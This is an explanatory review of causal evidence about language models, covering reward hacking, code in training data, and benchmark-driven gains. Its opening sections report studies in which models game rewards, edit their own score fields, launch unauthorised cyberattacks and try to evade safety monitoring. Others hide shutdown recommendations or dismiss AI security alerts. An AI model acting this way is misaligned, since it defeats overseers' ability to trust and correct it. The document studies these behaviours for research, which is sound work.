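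Other agents can have an even larger influence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record.

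Vaid's experiments establish a cause because they changed what the agents saw without changing the models. They also show that benchmark runs are not independent when agents share a workspace.

### Training on rewards that a model can game

Experiments that change the training itself show that flawed rewards can teach models to cheat. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios with weaknesses that a model could exploit. In one, the model had to submit code in a structured file that also contained a field for its score, and models learned to change the score instead of solving the task. In all four, models consistently learned to exploit the weakness through ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to cheat.

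Anthropic tried this with a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, its researchers trained the model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and concluded that it sought reward only within the current task.

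They also concluded that frequent reward hacking during training can lead a model to take a long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task. To show that flaws in the training tasks caused this behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning in general, researchers would need to train the same starting model on tasks without those flaws and compare the results.

Based on these experiments, flawed training tasks are a plausible cause of high cheating rates in released models. But the experiments can't show that xAI used more such tasks to train Grok 4.7 than OpenAI used to train Astra, because neither covered how those models were trained.

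Cheating may also have causes other than flawed rewards. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to cheat but contain no examples of cheating. Depending on the documents, the models cheated more or less often afterwards. The researchers call the work preliminary. If the result holds more widely, how often a model cheats may depend partly on how much its training text discusses cheating by AI, which outsiders usually can't find out. Newer models have probably been trained on more of this discussion, so release date could be a confounder here too.

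### Changing the situation at random

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute avoid comparing models wherever they can. They tested 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something people would disapprove of. For example, a model sorting email could mark a security alert about AI as spam, and a model choosing which messages a chief executive should see could hide one that recommended shutting the model down.

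The researchers varied 12 features of these situations. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaving would serve the model's goals, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and those of the people it worked for. The other six included the calendar date and instructions to act independently. For each run, the researchers drew the value of every feature at random, independently of the others. They collected more than 600,000 runs and fitted the model

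log-odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each *c* is the effect of one feature on the log-odds. When the analysis combines several models, *b* has a separate value for each pair of model and workplace. These values absorb everything that makes one model misbehave more than another in the same workplace, including differences in the models' developers, size and training data.

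Because the features were randomised, they had no systematic connection to any hidden property of the models that could confound their effects, so an E-value is unnecessary. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well.

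At first the researchers often saw no misbehaviour, so they had to revise the workplaces to produce enough to study. Such revisions can bias even an experiment. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will tend to fall because they tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their revisions on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

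The researchers have less confidence in their comparisons between models. More capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts over goals, though this varied substantially from model to model. Nobody assigned capability at random, and more capable models also tend to be newer and to have had different post-training. The 600,000 runs give about 26,000 observations per model, but the trend is based on four groups of only five or six models each, some of which may share a developer or a base model.

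## Whether computer code in the training data improves reasoning

Developers often train language models on code even when they don't expect people to use them for programming, partly because of a common belief that code teaches a model to reason. Meta raised the share of code from 4.5 percent of the training data for Llama 2 to 17 percent for Llama 3 (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, *To Code, or Not to Code?*, 2025). An early argument for the belief came from comparing a few released models, and researchers have since studied the question with a regression across 92 models and with controlled runs.

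### Tracing GPT-3.5's reasoning to code

Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace its abilities to their sources in the essay *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* One of these abilities was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. The essay compares these OpenAI models:

| Model | Training, according to the essay | Chain-of-thought reasoning |
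|---|---|---|
| davinci | Text | None |
| text-davinci-001 | Mainly text, then instruction tuning | Weak |
| code-cushman-001 | Mainly code | Sometimes better than text-davinci-001, despite its smaller size |
| code-davinci-002 | Text and code | Strong |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 with further instruction tuning | Strong |

Text-davinci-001 reasoned only weakly after instruction tuning, so Fu and colleagues named code the "number one suspect" for the source of step-by-step reasoning. They added that Google's PaLM, which could also reason in steps, had some code in its training data, and that writing a program resembles breaking a task into smaller ones.

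The essay describes these observations as correlations, says there is "no hard evidence" that code is the cause, and calls the idea a hypothesis its authors tend to believe.

It lists other differences between the models. OpenAI probably did not build code-davinci-002 from davinci. The newer model was trained on data up to 2021 instead of 2019 and could read about four times as much text at once. It may also have been much larger. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of adding code.

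It is also uncertain how much code each model was trained on. A correction to the essay says that OpenAI probably trained both 001 models on a mixture of text and code. If so, text-davinci-001 can't serve as the example of a model trained without code. The essay also gives PaLM's share of code as 5 percent in one place and 8 percent in another. Only the developers' records could settle such points, as with janus's mistake about RLHF.

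Fu and colleagues suggested comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 and Flan-T5, two Google models of similar size, to separate the effect of code from that of instruction tuning. But the Google models have a different architecture, which would have confounded this comparison too.

Open models offer more closely matched pairs, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) note in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that Code Llama also saw more data in total, because Meta made it by training Llama 2 further on code. They also note that such a pair only allows a comparison with and without the extra code, so it can't show how the effect changes with the amount.

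### A regression on 92 open models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used many more models. They collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded three kinds of features:

- The architecture, such as the number of parameters and layers.
- The training data, including the total amount and the percentages from the web, code, books, reference works and academic writing.
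- The text that each model writes when given an empty prompt, such as how often it uses question words.

They then used decision trees to predict each model's scores on 12 tests. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether code makes up more than 20 percent of the data. The software, XGBoost, builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

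For each test, the researchers started by predicting scores from only the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then kept adding the feature that most reduced the prediction error until no feature helped noticeably. The extra features reduced the average error by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the test. The largest gain was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points.

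Models trained on more code did better on HumanEval, a programming test, but worse on four language tests: Lambada, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC Challenge. The gains and losses appeared mainly above 20 to 25 percent code. Liu and colleagues concluded that about 8 percent code is best for language tests alone, and that 15 to 25 percent is a good balance between language and programming.

The results for mathematics give less support to the 2022 hypothesis. The procedure did not select the share of code as a useful feature for either of the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, or for LogiQA2, a logic test. Code may still affect scores on these tests. The shares of the different kinds of data add up to 100 percent, so other shares can carry some of the same information as the share of code. For GSM8K, the procedure did select the shares of books and reference works.

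### Why a useful predictor may have no effect

To find out how the trees used each feature, Liu and colleagues calculated Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here, the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one model and the average prediction for all models. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

φ(j) = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

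If we learn a model's features one at a time in a given order, S is the set of features that come before *j*, and v(S) is the average prediction for models with those features.

For example, suppose the average prediction is a score of 50. For one model, the prediction is 56 based on its share of code alone, 60 based on its amount of training data alone, and 62 based on both. The share of code adds 6 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The Shapley value for the amount of data is 8, and the two values add up to the 12-point difference from the average prediction.

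A Shapley value describes the predictor, which can rely on a feature that has no effect on the models. Suppose half the models are old, have 5 percent code and score 40. The other half are new, have 20 percent code and score 60, and their higher score is due only to better text filtering by their developers. If the table includes the share of code but not the date, trees can predict every score from the share of code. The Shapley value of code is then +10 for each new model, even though adding code to an old model would not change its score.

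Recording the release date would only partly solve this problem. In this example, the date and the share of code always change together, so either one alone predicts the scores perfectly. Each would have a Shapley value of +5, which still gives code half the credit.

Liu and colleagues did not include release date or developer among their features. If newer models tend to have both more code and better data, leaving out release date should make code look more helpful than it is, so this omission can't easily explain why models with more code did worse on language tests. A more plausible explanation is that some of the models with the most code, such as Salesforce's CodeGen, came from developers who mainly wanted a programming model and had less reason to choose good prose for training.

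The 92 models include five that the researchers trained themselves, so the data are not purely observational. Each of the five has 220 million parameters, and their training data contained 0, 20, 60, 80 or 100 percent code. They could have influenced the results at very high shares of code, which are rare in general-purpose models.

The training data is also hard to measure, because many developers document it only in part. To estimate its makeup, Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the texts into categories. The share of code in these texts had a correlation of 0.68 with the share in the training data, so it explains only 46 percent of the variation in that share. This check covered only models trained on three public datasets.

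The researchers used the generated shares as additional features, not as substitutes for the documented ones. Using them to fill gaps in the documented shares would add error to the regression. If the errors were purely random, they would shrink the estimated effect of code to about 46 percent of its true size. Errors in the other shares would make it harder to adjust for those shares.

The paper also checks for publication bias, which arises when good results are more likely to become public than bad ones, by testing whether less precise estimates tend to be larger. The test covers only features of the architecture, such as how a model keeps track of word order, not the share of code in the training data. It also can't detect confounding, because a factor such as release date can bias precise and imprecise estimates equally.

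### What a sensitivity analysis would need

The trees do not produce the figures for a robustness value, the strength that a hidden factor would need to bring an estimate to zero. That requires an ordinary regression with a coefficient for the share of code, its standard error and the degrees of freedom. A researcher could calculate these from the public database that Liu and colleagues released:

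1. Choose one test, such as GSM8K, and remove the five models that the researchers trained themselves, which leaves 87.
2. Add the release date and developer of each model from its documentation.
3. Keep only models with documented data shares.
4. Decide what code should replace. The shares add up to 100 percent, so more code always means less of something else. Leaving the web share out of the regression makes the coefficient describe the effect of replacing web text with code.
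5. Fit the regression below.
6. Convert the t-value of τ into a robustness value, and compare this with the strength of a measured factor such as release date.

score = constant + τ·code + β₁·books + β₂·reference + β₃·academic + β₄·log parameters + β₅·log data + β₆·date + developer + error

The 87 models come from about 20 developers. Estimating seven slopes and 20 developer effects leaves at most 60 degrees of freedom, and fewer if some models have missing data. With 60 degrees of freedom, a t-value of 2 would give a robustness value of 23 percent, and a t-value of 4 would give 40 percent. Liu and colleagues did not run this regression, so the actual t-value is unknown.

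Even a high t-value would rest on less evidence than the number of models suggests. After adjustment for developer, only developers that released models with different shares of code contribute to the estimate of τ. This excludes the seven developers with only one model in the database. Another 17 models belong to the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on a single dataset and a version of it without duplicates, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of code.

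The regression also assumes that each extra percentage point of code has the same effect, which can't be right if scores rise and then fall. The researcher could limit the analysis to models with less than 25 percent code, but that would exclude more models.

### Training small models with more or less code

Liu and colleagues tested their findings by training new models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the training that the settings were designed for. All settings except the data mix were the same, including the random seed. The table shows the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict the right answer, so lower is better.

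| Share of code | HumanEval | Lambada | Winogrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 | 2.300 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 | 2.293 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 | 2.295 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 | 2.295 |

As the regression predicted, more code helped with programming, and results on the two language tests were best at 10 percent code. The differences on GSM8K were tiny. Each mix had only one run, so any of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. No model had less than 10 percent code in its training data, so the experiment can't show whether some code is better than none, and it didn't test the supposed optimum of 8 percent.

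A second set of runs tested another finding from the regression, that models trained on more web text do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The results only partly supported this finding. Accuracy fell from 28.9 percent with 30 percent web text to 28.4 percent with 50 percent and 28.0 percent with 90 percent, a total drop of only about 7 of the 817 questions. A second measure, based on how strongly the model preferred true answers to false ones, was best at 50 percent web text.

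In a much larger experiment at the AI company Cohere, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100 percent. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, such as answering questions and completing sentences, and on two tests of factual knowledge.

| Share of code | Reasoning, compared with no code | Knowledge, compared with no code |
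|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | About the same as at 25% | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 3.4 percent would raise a score of 50 to 51.7. Reasoning scores were highest with 25 percent code, but the nearest other shares tested were 0 and 50 percent, so the true optimum could be anywhere between those two.

The paper's abstract reports a larger gain in reasoning, of up to 8.2 percent. That figure comes from a model trained first on equal amounts of code and text, then mainly on text. Another model, trained only on code in the first stage and on 10 percent code in the second, gained 8.8 percent. Code made up about 55 percent of its training overall. A model trained on 50 percent code throughout gained only 3.2 percent. The order of training therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of code, and a table listing only each model's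 total share of code would not show this.

Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on different mixes of code and text, using five random seeds for each mix. In one set of runs they kept the total data at 132 billion tokens, so code replaced text, and in another they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added code. They also trained models on equally large amounts of text alone, because otherwise any benefit of the added code could have come from having more data.

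Code helped when the answer had a strict structure. One task was to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas. On the harder examples from one version of this task, assuming a linear trend, accuracy would be about 4 points higher with 25 percent code than with no code, and 15 points higher with all code. The models did not get better at closing brackets, so they seem to have learned more than what a formula looks like.

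Code also helped with arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When code replaced text, this benefit peaked at 40 to 50 percent code. But models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at understanding implied meanings and at general knowledge. Performance on these tasks fell even when the amount of text stayed the same, so having less text isn't the only cause.

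Petty and colleagues also looked at the trend across a large collection of tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code made the results significantly more varied and improved performance on the tasks that benefited most. The average effect across those tasks was not significant, so the paper's statement that code tends to improve performance overall goes somewhat further than this test supports.

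### Code with and without explanations

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the claim that code improves reasoning. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated standalone programs, with comments removed, from text that mixes code with explanations. They then trained models with and without the programs, keeping the mixed text in both cases.

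Including programs in the training data improved programming but lowered overall performance on mathematics tests by 14 percent. The drop was largest on difficult tests such as MATH and OlympiadBench, and small on the easier GSM8K. Code also lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so removing code increased the share of everything else, including mathematics. If a training mix has 20 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, removing the code raises the share of mathematics to 12.5 percent. Part of the apparent harm from code may therefore come from having less mathematics in the mix. This is still the right comparison for a developer with a fixed amount of training, but it doesn't show that code itself damages mathematical reasoning.

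They suggest that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from text combining code, ordinary language and mathematics. Both versions of their model were trained on this mixed text, so removing the programs from one could not test that explanation. In a separate experiment, they gave more weight to mathematical examples with clear, structured steps without increasing the total amount of mathematics. Scores on difficult problems rose substantially, while programming scores fell by only about 1 percent.

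Some results from Aryabumi and colleagues fit this explanation. In models trained only on code, replacing 15 percent of the code with material such as programming discussions and notebooks improved language reasoning by 6.3 percent. But replacing 10 percent with high-quality synthetic Python problems improved it by 9 percent, so the quality of the code seems to matter too.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to separate the effects of different properties of code. The study altered the code in instruction data, for example by removing whitespace, shuffling comments or rewriting programs as pseudocode, and compared the effects across five model families. Without this separation, "code in the training data" can mean very different material, just as "RLHF" can mean different kinds of training.

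### How close the regression came

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) also compares models trained with 25, 35 and 45 percent code. In models with 1 billion parameters, more code correlated with lower scores on HellaSwag (−0.94) and PIQA (−0.77), but with higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). The exact correlations are uncertain because the comparison includes only three shares of code. The table compares the regression on released models with the controlled runs.

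| Outcome | Regression on 92 models | Controlled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Better with more code | Better with more code |
| HellaSwag | Worse with more code | Worse in Zhao and colleagues and *The Magic Correlations* |
| ARC Challenge, a science test | Worse with more code | Better in *The Magic Correlations* |
| GSM8K | Share of code not selected | Little effect in Zhao and colleagues |
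| Best share for language tests | About 8% | 25% in Aryabumi and colleagues |

The regression did well at identifying which kinds of task benefit from code, but less well at identifying the best share of code for language. It recommended 15 to 25 percent code for a balance of language and programming. The controlled runs are compatible with that recommendation but tested too few shares to confirm such a narrow range. The agreement is also not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues knew the earlier experimental results and included some of their own controlled runs in the regression's data. The size of the effect can't be compared because the regression didn't estimate it.

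These results don't settle the hypothesis about GPT-3.5. Models with a few hundred million parameters are too small for the chain-of-thought reasoning that Fu and colleagues wanted to explain, so most of the controlled runs measured simpler abilities. Zhao and colleagues found that standalone programs did the most harm on the harder mathematics tests, but Liu and colleagues left those tests out because few base models could solve any of the problems. The code that OpenAI used may also have included comments and explanations, and an experiment that removes comments can't rule out a benefit from learning to read code and prose together.

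## Whether newer models make better use of computing power

Newer language models usually score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Better architectures and training methods may explain this, but as König and colleagues warned, training data changed over the same years, so a trend over time can't show which change raised the scores.

### A lead of 7 points and a lead of 19

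Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted the regression

accuracy = chance + α·max(0, log compute − c) + θ·new + error

"Chance" is the score from guessing, or 25 percent on a test with four options per question. The regression assumes accuracy stays at that level until log compute reaches a threshold *c*, then rises in a straight line. "New" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones with the same compute.

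The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both leads were statistically significant with standard errors clustered by model family. The regressions explained 94 percent of the variation in MMLU scores and 90 percent in GSM8K scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected a cause that the table could not include, which they call training on the test task. This means using knowledge about a test to shape a model's training. It differs from training on the test questions, which is widely regarded as cheating. From late 2023, the developers of Qwen and OLMo added instructions with example answers to the text used to train their base models. Stability AI rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly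 by checking which ones did best on benchmarks. Outsiders can't tell how much of this kind of training any of these models had.

### Giving every model the same practice

The researchers gave all 56 models more practice instead of trying to measure how much each had already had. For MMLU, they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 mathematics problems.

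| Test | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal fine-tuning | Share of the lead that vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | 93% |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points | 97% |

Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The older models had caught up, and some that had been guessing improved by more than 10 points.

This experiment set a suspected hidden factor, how prepared each model was, to the same level in every model, whereas a sensitivity analysis only considers a hypothetical one. Nobody needed to know how prepared each model was originally. This works only if practice eventually stops helping. Suppose a newer model has already seen 50,000 practice questions and an older one has seen none. After each sees another 100,000, the newer model is still 50,000 ahead, and the two are equally prepared only if those extra 50,000 no longer make a difference.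 The performance gap between newer and older models disappeared after the practice, which is some evidence that they don't.

The fine-tuning settings could also have favoured the older models. To check this, the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models with their original settings. The gap remained about half a point.

They then tried to produce the gap on purpose. They took the older models, left out those with less compute than the smallest newer one, and fine-tuned one copy of each of the rest. The fine-tuned copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. One would expect this if only some of the newer models had been trained for the tests, since all of the copies had. When both groups were then fine-tuned, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

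### Knowing more or being better at multiple choice

Results on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, show what the newer models had learned. Researchers normally score these tests by checking which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists the answers and has the model pick one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

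| Test | Lead in the usual format | Lead as multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models were better at multiple choice and had not simply memorised the answers or learned more facts, because the questions were the same in both formats. When the researchers made the opposite change on MMLU, from multiple choice to the likelihood format, the lead fell to 0.8 points.

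There is no equally clear check for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as what the answers should look like. The newer models' lead on that test could therefore have been a real difference in skill that the additional training erased.

The researchers also divided the models in the same table by language instead of date. After adjusting for compute, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. After equal fine-tuning, the leads shrank to 0.9 and 1.1 points. The original gaps could easily have led someone to conclude wrongly that learning Chinese makes a model better at mathematics.

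Equal fine-tuning also shrank the differences between model families. Qwen 1.5 had looked far more efficient than Llama 2, and no Pythia model had done better than chance, but afterwards all three families followed much the same trend. The large developer effects that Mertens and colleagues found in their 809 models might therefore partly reflect preparation for the test.

Practice also changed how suddenly ability seemed to appear as models grew. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above chance only at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After training on 64,000 practice questions, that threshold was 23 times lower. Small models trained on the question format could do much of what had seemed possible only for large ones.

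### How robust the lead would have looked

Calculating a robustness value requires a standard error or the gain in R² from adding the treatment, and the paper gives neither for the two headline leads. Its appendix does give standard errors for a closely related quantity, the part of each lead that disappears with fine-tuning. The estimates are 7.1 points with a standard error of 1.8 for MMLU, and 16.8 with a standard error of 3.2 for GSM8K. With about 51 degrees of freedom, these give:

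| Test | t-value | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 42% |
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 51% |

These values are only a rough guide to the headline leads, because the change in a score after fine-tuning varies for different reasons than the score itself. They would also be wrong if the standard errors are clustered, and the appendix doesn't specify whether they are.

Practice on the test task apparently explained nearly all of the newer models' lead, although values like these might have reassured a researcher before the fine-tuning experiment. To explain away the lead, an unrecorded factor would have had to account for more than 40 percent of the variation in both release date and test score that remained after accounting for compute. Practice on the test task could have such a large effect because many developers adopted it at about the same time, which tied it closely to release date.

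Whether practice is a confounder depends on the question. If the question is how being newer affects a model's scores, practice is a mediator, because it is one of the things that changed with time. The causal diagram in the paper's appendix treats it this way. If the question is whether better architectures raised the scores, practice is a confounder, because developers changed architectures and practice in the same years. Equal fine-tuning is then the right adjustment.

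The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests. Only 20 of the 56 have training dates in 2024, and those 20 come from eight developers, with Qwen accounting for eight of them. The result was similar when the cut-off was moved to September 2023 or January 2024. Newer models still led by 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning again removed most of these leads.

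The adjustment was less complete on harder tests, for which the researchers reused the same practice data.

| Test | Newer models' lead | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

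The leads on the last two tests remained significant. The newer models may really be better at these tests, or the practice questions may not have matched them well enough. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four answers per question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This suggests the mismatch explains at least part of the remaining lead.

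### Ability now or ability after training

One objection to equal fine-tuning is that people use models as they are released, while the adjusted score measures how good a model becomes after further training. Someone who needs multiple-choice questions answered today benefits from a model already trained on such questions, whoever arranged that training. In König and colleagues' terms, the objection concerns construct validity.

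The adjusted score seems fairer for a claim about compute, because the fine-tuning needed very little compute compared with the original training. If so little extra training can erase the newer models' lead, that lead is weak evidence that newer methods make better use of compute in the original training. The unadjusted score may still be the right one for a customer choosing an assistant.

Large differences between the models remained after fine-tuning, and they followed compute even more closely than before. The regressions then explained 99 percent of the variation on MMLU and 96 percent on GSM8K. It would be a more serious problem if fine-tuning had made all the models alike.

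Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept that the question has changed and say they measure "model potential". They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

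The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average ranked 76 percent of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86 percent of the variation in scores.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the new rankings are better, because fine-tuning could impose its own order on the models. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against that possibility. Among base models, the error in predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning was a good guide to benchmark scores afterwards, so the fine-tuned rankings seem to reflect differences that already existed between the models.

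The method needs a training set for every benchmark, and many newer benchmarks don't have one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training set with reinforcement learning at test time. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, much closer together.

### Halving the compute every eight months

Benchmark scores are only one way to measure whether compute goes further than it used to. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. They collected published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given loss had fallen. In simplified form, their equation is

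loss = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and *t* is the time in years. The rates *a* and *b* describe progress. If *b* is 0.9, a model trained a year later does as well as if it had about 2.5 (e^0.9) times as much data.

The regression doesn't estimate *b* directly. It estimates the exponent β, which describes how much more data helps, and the product βb, which describes how much the passing of a year helps. Progress is the second number divided by the first:

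- For data, βb is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so *b* is 0.90 a year.
- For parameters, αa is 0.004 and α is 0.068, so *a* is 0.06 a year.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to 0.96. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every 0.69/0.96 years, or about 8.7 months. The published median, calculated by resampling the models, is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

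At about this rate, progress from 2014 to 2023 would be equivalent to using 22,000 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues are wary of this figure because they never observed a saving of even 10,000 times in their data. They also warn that better methods and larger models arrived together, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate, and that their equation can't distinguish better algorithms from better data.

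### Differences between developers in the same year

The equation assumes that all developers are equally skilled in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe and that a developer's skill probably affects how much data and compute it uses. Skill would then be a hidden factor linked to one of the variables in the regression.

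The amount of data a company uses could be positively or negatively correlated with the quality of its methods. Companies with the most data may also have the best methods, because both depend on good engineering. But a company with better methods may use less data because it needs less to stay ahead of its rivals.

Whitfill works out the consequences for a simpler equation that includes only data. The result can be written as

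estimated progress = (b − g·s) / (1 + s)

Here *b* is the true rate of progress and *g* is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the amount of data. The hidden link, *s*, is how much the logarithm of a developer's hidden efficiency rises with the logarithm of its data among models of the same date. The estimated exponent is the true one multiplied by 1 + *s*. If the developers with the most data are also the most skilled, *s* is positive and the regression understates progress, while it overstates progress if they are less skilled.

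To find out how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated models using the real dates and data sizes from the 2024 study. True progress was 45 percent a year. When the correlation between hidden skill and data was 0.5, the regression estimated progress at 16.5 percent, and when it was −0.5, at 93 percent. Working backwards, both results match the formula with a *g* of about 0.95 and an *s* of plus or minus 0.255:

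- (0.45 − 0.24) / 1.255 ≈ 0.165
- (0.45 + 0.24) / 0.745 ≈ 0.93

Whitfill cautions that the exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ in skill. But the direction of the error depends only on whether a correlation is positive or negative, and nobody has measured that correlation.

### An exponent of 0.04 or 0.37

One comparison suggests that the regression on published models overstates progress. The regression put the exponent β at 0.04, while experiments that changed the amount of data and kept the algorithm fixed put it at about 0.37. Progress is βb divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill presents this ninefold overstatement as a first-pass estimate.

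Because the factor of nine applies to a rate of growth, its effect would compound over time. If it applied to the whole estimate, the time needed to halve compute would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. The saving between 2014 and 2023 would fall from a factor of 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

But the formula suggests that hidden skill can't explain the whole difference between the exponents. If it did, *s* would be 0.04/0.37 − 1, or −0.89. The same bias would also have inflated βb, because a regression that gives data too little credit for the falling loss gives time too much. Solving the formula for *b* with an estimate of 0.90 and a *g* of 0.95 gives

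b = 0.90 × 0.11 − 0.89 × 0.95 ≈ −0.75

This would mean that methods got so much worse each year that a model needed twice as much data as one from the year before, which is implausible. The simplified equation leaves out the number of parameters, so this is not a precise test, but it suggests that much of the difference between the exponents has another cause. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two kinds of study could differ for many reasons.

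Ho and colleagues had already noticed the discrepancy. Their results imply that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, close to the 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in experiments in 2020 but far from the roughly 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022. Their explanation is that the two experimental curves have similar slopes over a middle range of compute and separate above and below it. About 80 percent of the published models with known compute fall within that range, so they provide little evidence about which curve is right.

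Another possible cause is that text is partly unpredictable, so some loss will remain however good the model is. The main equation leaves out this irreducible loss. If the portion that more data can reduce is only a tenth of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 for that portion looks like 0.037 for the total. Ho and colleagues doubted that this mattered, because adding a term for the irreducible loss hardly changed the exponents. But their check can't rule out the explanation. The estimate for the added term was almost exactly zero, which made the new equation nearly identical to the old one, and they note that their data are poorly suited to estimating it.

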